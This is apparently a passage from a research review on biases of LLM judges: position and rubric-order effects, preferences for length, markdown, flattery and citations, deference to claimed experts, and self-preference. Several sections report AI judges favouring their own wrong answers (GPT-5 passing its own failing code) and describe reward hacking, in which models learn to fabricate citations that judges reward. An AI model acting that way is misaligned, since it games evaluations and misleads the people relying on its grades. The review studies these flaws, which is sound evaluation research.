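In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, with reasoning switched off or kept short where possible. They measured position bias on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions, as the distance between the first position's win rate and one half, |P(A wins) − 0.5|. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

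Most of the judges also assessed the same pairs three to five times. The table shows six of these judges. The "Own majority" column shows how often a single run matched the judge's most frequent verdict on MT-Bench. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Position bias | Own majority | Changed by swap, MT-Bench | Changed by swap, JudgeBench |
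|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 99.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 96.1% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 94.3% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable judges and also the most biased by position. Repeating a prompt measures the variance in a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't detect a systematic error such as position bias, because the answers stay in the same order and the order affects every repetition in the same way. A judge that always answered "A" would have a consistency rate of 100%, even though its verdicts would carry no information about the answers and would all favor the other answer after a swap.

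*MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, also found that verdicts from its judge, Gemini-3-pro, were 83% to 87% consistent across three runs, while win rates shifted sharply with the order of the videos. To compare the judge with human graders, the study always showed the human-made video first and took the majority of three verdicts. Because all three verdicts used the same order, taking the majority did not remove the position bias.

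Repeating a prompt still helps to interpret a swap. Two runs can differ only if at least one departs from the majority verdict, so Qwen 3 8B can change at most about 1 verdict in 100 when the order stays the same. Swapping the answers changed 19 in 100, nearly all because of the order. For Minimax M2.7, chance could explain up to 11 of the 18 changes. The rest could be order effects in both directions, which would cancel out and leave its bias score low.

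The position bias of 0.192 is hard to interpret on its own. If a judge never declared a tie, its position bias could not exceed half the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. For Qwen 3 8B, that limit would be about 0.09. Ties can lower the first position's win rate even when a judge is unbiased, which may explain the difference and makes the share of changed verdicts the safer measure.

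### Order within a rubric

Order can also affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, because it often chooses the score from a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated this choice as a multiple-choice question. They had six judges score each answer with the five score descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31% of the time and the first only 12%. Each of these two models favored the same end of the list on all four datasets, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five positions about equally often.

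When a prompt asked for scores on four or six criteria at once, a criterion's position in the list also significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion was 0.80 points higher on a five-point scale in its best position than in its worst. This may be because the judge writes the scores one after another, so earlier scores can influence later ones.

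These shifts can change which answer wins. Averaging scores over the ten orders of the score descriptions, instead of always using the standard order, changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall lean, but its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

### What kind of error this is

Position bias is hard to explain as a good rule misapplied, because the order of two answers is normally arbitrary. Unshuffled training data could be an exception. Norman and colleagues note that the standard way of loading RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, always puts the better answer first. CALM has the same flaw. A judge trained on such data would learn to prefer the first answer because that was always correct in training. But that would not explain why some judges favour the second answer, or why the direction of the bias changes between tasks.

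Slips in writing down the verdict account for a small part of these errors at most. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that small judges sometimes open with the letter of one answer and then reason their way to the other, which looks like a slip. This happened in 0% to 5.5% of the pairs in which the judge opened with a verdict. Qwen 3 8B's errors recur almost every time, which slips should not do. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) also used four judges' internal activity before they gave a verdict to predict which verdicts would reverse when the answers were swapped. Slips should not be so predictable. But the signal may only reflect how hard the comparison was, and the study does not show that it causes the reversals.

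The evidence fits better with a default that judges use when they are undecided. Some software saves time by reading a judge's verdict from the probabilities of its first token, even if the judge would have started with something else. Villuri and colleagues examined 924 pairs on which small Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed the forced verdict on 829 of these pairs, and on 827 of those the judge picked the answer shown first both times. When the judges could write before deciding, they reversed on 47.5% of the pairs, about the rate expected from random choices. Their accuracy was near chance either way. The judges evidently could not tell which answer was better, and when forced to choose they usually picked the first. The experiment covers only one family of models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

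Results from larger judges are consistent with this. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the correct label over 95% of the time, and swapping the order of the answers changed about 2% of their verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was right 64.5% of the time, and swapping changed 37% of its verdicts. Order seems to matter more when the judge has trouble telling the answers apart, and that depends on both the judge and the answers.

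If under-specification produces this default, supplying the missing information should weaken it. Xu and colleagues found that telling judges to ignore the order of the score options left the position effect at 99% of its original strength, while worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced it to 66%. Information about position can also shift the default. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) added a false statement favouring the second position to the prompt. The share of cases in which a Qwen judge chose the first position on all four calls then fell by 5.9 percentage points, and the share in which it always chose the second rose by 2.9 points.

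The default amounts to a bad rule with an action deficiency: "if the answers seem equal, pick the first." The action is wrong when the judge could declare a tie. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 could declare ties and did so for identical answers, but it often picked the first of two similar ones. If the format forbids ties, the judge has to pick an answer, and the mistake is counting that choice as a real preference.

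Some judges may follow the cruder rule "the first answer is better", or its mirror image, even when the difference in quality is clear. Claude-3-Haiku reversed itself on 77% of the software-development pairs and GPT-4 on only 17%, so many of the pairs had differences that a judge could detect. But Claude-3-Haiku may have been unable to detect them, in which case it was using a default too. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes isolating the default by showing a judge two identical answers and counting how often it prefers one. Detecting the cruder rule would require pairs in which the judge reliably scores one answer much higher when it sees each alone. If the order still reversed those verdicts, the judge's inability to tell the answers apart could not be the reason.

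## Length, tone, citations and majority opinion

Length, tone, citations and agreement with the majority often indicate an answer's quality, unlike the order in which two answers appear. A judge that uses these cues is following rules that would usually serve a human grader well, and it goes wrong only in the exceptions. Errors from these cues are therefore the closest match to Reason's misapplied good rules.

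| Cue | Sound rule | Exception | Countersign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Fuller answers are often better | The extra text is padding | The same point keeps coming back |
| Tone | Careful writers usually sound calm | A good answer has an angry or gushing style | The reasoning is intact |
| Citation | People who cite a source have often checked the claim | The source is invented | The judge has no way to check it |
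| Expert's verdict | Experts are usually right | The expert is wrong or barely looked | The judge's own check contradicts it |
| Majority | Agreement is some evidence | The majority is invented or ill-informed | The claim comes with no grounds |

### Where the rules may get their strength

Much of the practice that strengthens a rule in a language model may come from preference data, the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that developers use to train reward models. Developers then use a reward model's scores for answers as the reward when they train another model.

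In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many open reward models. People had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. These preferences are modest, but a model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn to rely on lists and jargon when judging answers.

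The study then tested whether models rely on such features more than people do. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with those of the reward models (+0.36).

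In ordinary answers, jargon probably comes with expertise, so people often choose the answer that contains it. When answers were rewritten to add jargon without adding expertise, people liked them less, but the reward models still favoured them and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found that longer answers tended to score higher in three reward models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.39. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained models with a reward that measured only length and reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. It traced the effect of length mainly to reward models, which easily picked up length biases in the preference data.

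*WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models at different scales, also found that human preferences correlate with length, and that model predictions correlate with it more strongly. As training went on, the models' accuracy stayed about the same on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but rose slowly on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Reason's point about general rules would lead us to expect this, since models get more practice with the ordinary case than with the exception. Larger models and more data also weakened the dependence on style, so models do eventually learn exceptions.

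Preference data is therefore a plausible but unproven origin. Most of the measurements come from reward models, and the developers of the leading LLM judges do not publish their training data. The older data also cannot explain why the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests penalize padded answers.

### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether the length of an answer affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02, so none of these can be distinguished from zero.

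Soumik (2026), in a different study also called *Judging the Judges*, had longer answers written for the test, whereas Norman and colleagues used existing ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts, so an ideal judge would declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that the longer answer always wins. A second set of 25 pairs compared a complete answer, which was the better one, with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.

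All five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so the results can be put side by side.

| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs (Soumik) | Chose the complete answer, cut pairs (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
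| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% |

The two measures answer different questions. Suppose a judge's leaning towards an answer is a·Δq + b·Δℓ plus noise, where Δq is the difference in quality, Δℓ the difference in length, and b the judge's preference for length itself. Across a set of pairs, the covariance between the leaning and length is then

a·cov(Δq, Δℓ) + b·var(Δℓ).

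With natural answers, the first term can mask the effect of b or produce a similar one. If the longer answers in a set happen to be worse, the scores of a judge biased toward length may show no correlation with length. If the longer answers happen to be better, the scores of a judge with no length bias will still correlate positively with length. A padding test tries to isolate b by holding Δq at zero, but it measures only a preference for padding, and only in pairs that differ in little else.

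The near-zero correlations are still a little odd. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a judge that mostly agrees with people should show some correlation with length even if it has no bias toward length. Computing the same correlation for the human verdicts on MT-Bench would show whether length and quality are unrelated in that set.

Results differ on other natural answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM verdicts on answers to scientific questions, using a regression to separate the effect of length from those of citations and unique content. Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlation on MT-Bench was practically zero, favored longer answers in a set of 169 pairs called ResearchQA. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised an answer's chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points with Llama and by 21.4 points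 with the human experts. Because the judge made less use of length than the experts did on these questions, its preference is hard to call a bias.

Soumik's scores come from only 50 pairs, so their standard error can be as large as 0.14. Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance, but the scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are unlikely to be. In 16 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the score counted the original as the longer answer. The preference also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

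The contrast between the two sets of pairs supports the comparison with Reason better than any single score does. Llama and the two Gemini models nearly always chose correctly when the longer answer was also more complete, but tended to choose wrongly when the extra length added little. A misapplied good rule should produce this pattern, with errors concentrated where the cue is a poor guide to quality.

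### Layout, flattery and emotional tone

Soumik also showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at +0.10. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference. The judges seem to favor formatting mostly where headings and lists tend to help a reader, rather than applying a crude rule that formatted text is always better.

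On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik takes this as proof of bias, but the two people, one of whom was Soumik, agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human verdicts on each of 100 pairs and found that people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. Their larger study makes the preference for lists look more like a taste that judges share with people than an error.

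Flattery is a clearer case. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques, and had a model make the answers more agreeable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models may be applying the rule that a good answer engages with the user's opinion, even when the answer only praises that opinion. Preference data may not be the cause, because the reward models in the same study favored flattery less than people did.

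An emotional tone has the opposite effect. In a 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues, LLM judges mostly stopped choosing a better answer once it sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Preferring the calmer answer is reasonable when comparing two strangers' explanations of a sum, since people who rant often don't check their arithmetic. In the test, however, the emotional answer still had the right sum, and the other answer was less clear. "Tone bias" covers at least two rules, since judges favor flattery but penalize anger.

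### Fake references in front of people and models

Fake citations are harder to detect than padding because the evidence against them is usually not in the text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented references as correctly formatted, relevant to the context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones unless someone looks them up. A judge without a search tool may therefore see no sign that a reference is fake.

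According to Lukassen and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as LLM judges.

Hou and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. Besides ResearchQA, they used 12,249 verdicts from a collection called SciArena, in which researchers judged pairs of answers. The human judges could open the cited sources, while the four LLM judges, all open models, saw only the text.

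Researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. One standard deviation more source variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the LLM judges. More citations in total lowered that chance by 3.5 points with researchers. Skywork-Critic, which was trained specifically to judge, was the only LLM judge with a much larger drop, at 12.8 points.

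The human experts and the LLM judges differed most on a visible countersign, a mismatch between an answer's citations and its reference list. Some ResearchQA answers cited a number that had no entry in the list, or listed a reference that the text never used. Each standard deviation of such mismatches was associated with a drop of about 10 points with the human experts, and the LLM judges showed no comparable drop. These are correlations from only 169 pairs, but a judge needs no search tool to spot a mismatch, because the citations and the reference list are both in the answer.

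The judges did respond to damaged references, however. Hou and colleagues also altered the reference list of one answer while leaving its text unchanged. Future years, wrong past years or shuffled title words lowered the preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and for two judges the drop could have been due to chance.

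Wrong past years did more harm than future years, which is strange because a paper can't have been published in the future. The judges may have memorised some of the correct dates. A simpler explanation is that random past years made the sources look old. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favour answers labelled as recent, and a judge following that rule would favour future dates most. The SciArena results are evidence against this explanation, since none of the four judges significantly preferred newer citations.

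Adding real references to an answer does not always make an LLM judge favour it. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added genuine references from papers, official documentation and trusted tutorials, which fitted the topic but not always the answer. This did not lead the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to prefer those answers. A second attempt, with five to seven references chosen to match the answers more closely, also failed.

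In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Both kinds of citation raised the models' error rates, while the prestige of the journal hardly mattered. The rise was largest, at 3 to 22 points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Simple deference cannot explain this, because a model that trusted the citation would have accepted the claim. The models seem instead to have doubted true claims because the source looked dubious. The same rule could explain why the 2026 judges avoid whichever answer carries a fake citation, although those judges were comparing answers and these models were assessing claims.

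### Claimed experts and majorities

Labelling an answer as written by an expert can change a verdict even without a citation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, GPT-4o compared two answers, one labelled as written by an expert and the other as of unknown origin. It chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when that answer had the expert label than when the labels were swapped. With the label "human" instead of "expert", the difference was only 7 points.

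In a follow-up to their main experiment, Brown and colleagues tested which part of a false expert note influences the judge. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a list of possible errors and marked the ones an agent had made. The researchers varied the note and counted how many additional errors the judge then marked.

Claims that an error was present had much more effect than requests to check for one. Claims from a domain expert had the most effect, and claims from another LLM judge had the least. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of equal length, so the word "expert" alone does not explain the result. The judge gave more weight to claims from more credible sources, which is sensible in itself.

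Even the least reliable notes carried too much weight. The writer of one admitted to having "only skimmed" the work and merely thought that the agent might have failed, yet the note still led to the reversal of about one in ten correct verdicts. Closer investigation did not protect the two Claude judges either. They changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps, although harder tasks may both require more steps and leave more room for doubt. The two open models showed the opposite pattern.

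Confident wording itself influences judges. The effect of Brown and colleagues' notes fell steadily as "definitely" became "likely", "appears" and "might". A careful listener would also give less weight to hedged testimony, provided that the speaker's confidence is informative. But the same rule may lead judges to mark down honest answers. Brown and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025) for the finding that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty, which is a mistake when the question is open and the hedged answer is therefore better. There is much less evidence on hedged answers than on hedged notes.

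Of these cues, majority opinion has the strongest mathematical justification. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But this result depends on the people being independent and better than chance. CALM's sentence that 60% to 90% of people prefer one assistant gives no information about who they were, how many there were or whether they had read the answers.

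The 2026 LLM judges hardly follow this sentence any more. In one example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claimed 90% and sets it aside because "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". The typed decision models follow it more often, and a claimed majority of 90% swayed every one of them more than a claimed majority of 60%. A larger majority should carry more weight if it is real, but these models gave it weight when nothing in the prompt supported the claim.

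### Is deference a mistake?

People disagree about whether a judge should trust a citation it cannot check. One argument for trusting it uses simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that answer A is better (odds of 3 to 2), then sees that only B cites a source. If the better answer is twice as likely as the worse one to be the only one with a citation, the citation is evidence for B. The odds become 3 to 4, and the judge should switch to B. A judge that was 97% sure of A should stay with A, because the same citation lowers its confidence only to 94%.

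On this view, an experiment that adds fake citations to worse answers measures the errors a rule causes in exceptional cases, but not how useful the rule is overall. A judge that changed its verdict only when the answers were close in quality might be using the citation correctly.

The argument against trusting citations is that the two-to-one ratio describes careful human writers, while LLM judges mostly read model output. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models 900 questions and found that the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, because a third of the questions had no correct citation and another third asked for obscure ones. Still, a model can invent a citation without effort, so a citation in its output is weak evidence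 that anyone checked the claim.

Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which citations existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A judge that followed this rule would reward fabricated citations, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to fabricate more, making citations a less reliable sign of quality. The experiment did not include such training. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, may be the cause of fake citations but that this is unproven.

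Once fabricated citations are common enough, it is reasonable to distrust citations by default. A second argument for distrust does not depend on how common fabrication is. An invented source makes an answer worse because it misleads readers who rely on it. If one is added to the better of two answers, the label marking that answer as better may no longer be correct.

Distrusting citations can mislead a judge just as trusting them can. A judge that cannot tell real sources from fake ones and marks down both will penalize writers who checked their sources. A judge can also penalize fake citations too heavily. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, citations appeared equally often on better and worse answers, so a citation was no evidence of which answer was originally better. In that case, only the harm done by the fake source could justify changing the verdict, and where one answer was clearly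 better, that harm would have to be large.

The dispute is easiest to settle for judges that can run their own checks. Brown and colleagues' Claude judges were wrong to defer to the expert, because their own checks had often given them better evidence than the expert's word. For a judge that sees only text, the answer depends on how often the citations in the material it grades are genuine, so a rule that is right for researchers' essays may be wrong for the output of a model that has learned what judges like.

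## Preference for a judge's own answers

Judges often grade their own answers, for example when a developer uses one model both to answer benchmark questions and to mark the answers, or trains a model on its own verdicts. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. It is harder to test than a preference for citations, because an experimenter can add a citation without changing the rest of an answer, but changing the author means replacing the text.

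Some of this preference is justified, because a model that solves more problems than the models it is compared with should pick its own solutions more often. The preference is harmful when the judge picks its own answer even though the other answer is better.

### Questions with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates justified from harmful self-preference by using questions whose answers a program can check. It uses 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge and a set of programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, judging each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts named different winners, the comparison counted as a tie.

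The informative pairs have exactly one correct answer. Among these pairs, the justified share is the proportion of the judge's votes for its own answer where that answer was correct. The harmful rate is the proportion of the judge's wrong answers that it preferred to the correct one.

For Qwen2.5-72B, the justified share was 97% in maths, 84% on facts and 85% in programming. Its harmful rate was also high, at 86%, 73% and 63%. The 86% is based on few mistakes, since the model rarely failed a maths problem that a rival solved, and it is an average that weights every rival equally. The model picked its own wrong answer every time against five of the rivals but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

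Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates. This seems to contradict *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found less self-preference in larger judges. The paper used the majority verdict of three other language models as the standard and measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than the majority did. The difference was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

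Both findings can be true. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better, g the share of those in which the judge picks it, and h the harmful rate. The judge then overstates its own win rate by

(1 − a)·h − a·(1 − g).

Suppose a strong judge has the better answer in 90% of comparisons. If it picks its own answer in 98% of those, and in 80% of the comparisons where its answer is worse (its harmful rate), it overstates its win rate by about 6 points. A weak judge might have the better answer in 30% of comparisons. If it picks its own answer in 70% of those and has a harmful rate of 50%, it overstates its win rate by 26 points. The strong judge has the higher harmful rate but overstates its win rate less because its answer is worse far less often.

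A judge that chose at random, with no preference for its own answers, would also have a harmful rate of 50%.

### A baseline for hard questions

A harmful rate counts only questions that the judge itself got wrong, and a model that cannot answer a question may also be bad at marking it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and left the better answer in place. The judge now had no answer of its own to favour. The remaining self-preference is the difference

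Δ = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer).

They applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant.

Individual judges differ widely from the average. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points above the baseline. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own 65.4%, which was 23.3 points above the baseline, and Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 62.0%, which was 19.3 points above. The average also counts any result that turned negative as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets the results of judges like the two larger ones here. Most measured self-preference therefore seems to be poor marking of hard questions, but a few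 of the larger judges still prefer their own answers by about 20 points.

The baseline can make a judge's preference for its own answers look larger or smaller than it is. It matches two answers only on being worse than the third, so a strong judge's slightly worse answer may be compared with a weaker model's much worse one, and the judge would be right to prefer its own. If the other model writes much like the judge, the baseline subtracts part of a real preference for familiar writing. Leaving out models from the judge's own family changed little, so this underestimate is probably small.

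### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that should be about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday prompts. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones, seeing each pair in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if the model chose its own answer both times.

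The study measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge chose its own answer, minus the rate at which it chose a designated target answer in pairs written by two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs and the target in 43%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% and the target in 42%, a self-preference of −23 points. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference either way.

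A judge can score near zero and still be unfair. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.1 points, but it chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs. It chose the target's answer in both orders about as rarely, so nearly all its verdicts depended on position.

The subtraction corrects for position bias but probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The target is an arbitrary member of each pair, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes them, that preference makes it choose its own answers more often without changing the baseline. The remaining effects of up to 31 points may therefore include general preferences that the judge's own answers happen to match, or real differences in quality that the two scoring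 models missed.

### Yes-or-no items

Self-preference might disappear if the judge sees one answer at a time and only has to say whether it meets an exact criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with twelve models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. One set of items came from instructions such as "no commas" and another from the hidden tests of 177 programming problems. A program could determine the right verdict on every item.

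They counted how often each judge passed items that an answer had failed, then divided the judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On the programming tests, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20.

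When GPT-5 judged its own code, it marked 128 of the 337 failed tests (38%) as passed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code. Some of this gap exists because bugs in GPT-5's code are harder to find. A majority vote of five judges, including GPT-5, also passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated models. When Pombal and colleagues kept only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as other code, depending on the other model. Exact criteria and equal difficulty therefore reduce the preference but don't remove it.

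The rubric items in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, are more subjective. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to the majority of five large judges, and the small Gemma 3 4B did so by 10.9. The two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. Scoring by item still seems preferable to direct comparison, since self-preference on the instruction-following set was clearly worse when judges compared two answers side by side.

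### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

A judge may recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. Pombal and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that judges better at identifying their own outputs also show more self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested this by asking nine judges whether they had written each answer. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judges correctly claimed and 0.72 for those they did not. On the instructions, the ratios were close, at 1.16 and 1.09. The direction of cause is uncertain even for programming, since a judge may claim an answer as its own because it finds the answer correct.

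Familiarity could have the same effect without any recognition. Researchers measure it as perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

A model tends to choose tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. If this familiarity fully explained the preference, a judge would favour another model's answer just as much when it was equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's own answers with other models' answers within the quarter that was most predictable for that judge. The ratio was still 1.48 on the programming tests, but close to 1 on the other two sets. The programming result suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation, although matching by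 quarter is coarse and the judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones in that quarter.

Rewriting the answers gives more direct evidence that surface style matters. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same attractive style. The extra wins that Llama 3.1 8B gave itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and those of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Both were base models, with no post-training. Rewriting would make an answer less recognisable and less familiar, so it cannot separate those two causes.

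A judge may also repeat the mistake it made when it answered. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" and later mark "Sydney" as correct, whoever wrote it. Models from one family, with similar training, should share more such mistakes. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, marked failed tests as passed 6 times as often in its own code as in unrelated models' code, and 9 times as often in code from GPT-5, another OpenAI model. Recognition of its own text cannot explain why it was more lenient with GPT-5's code than with its own, but the harder-to-spot bugs in GPT-5's code might.

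Judges from different model families also share mistakes. On items that every model had failed, the correct verdict was always "no", yet judges from five families agreed more than chance would predict on which items to pass.

### Does reasoning reduce self-preference?

Chen, Wei and colleagues also had five of their judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. The harmful rate fell in all 15 combinations of judge and task. On average, it fell from 50% to 29% in maths and from 52% to 32% in programming, but only from 66% to 54% on factual questions.

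Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their baseline. The table compares the two studies, and each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it. "Harmful" is Chen and colleagues' harmful rate in per cent, and "excess" is the part above the baseline in Roytburg and colleagues' study, in percentage points.

| Judge | Maths, harmful | Maths, excess | Facts, harmful | Facts, excess | Code, harmful | Code, excess |
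|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 → 23 | −5 → −7 | 48 → 41 | 0 → −12 | 65 → 21 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 → 21 | −4 → 4 | 73 → 69 | 23 → 10 | 44 → 35 | 9 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 → 19 | 9 → 19 | 64 → 40 | 10 → −5 | 48 → 33 | 7 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60 → 27 | −3 → 18 | 68 → 63 | 13 → 10 | 54 → 42 | 7 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71 → 56 | 12 → 8 | 76 → 57 | 17 → 10 | 50 → 30 | 1 → 2 |

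Reasoning seems to have an inconsistent effect on the excess over the baseline. With reasoning, the excess fell for every judge on factual questions and for most judges in programming, but in maths it rose sharply for two of the Qwen judges. This rise is uncertain because the maths results without reasoning are based on fewer than 30 wrong answers for each of these two judges.

The second study did not reproduce the large drops, even before subtracting the baseline. Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own wrong maths answers fell from 50% to 47%, compared with 57% to 19% in Chen and colleagues' study. On factual questions, the uncorrected figure rose for four of the five judges. The studies treated ties and order-dependent verdicts differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

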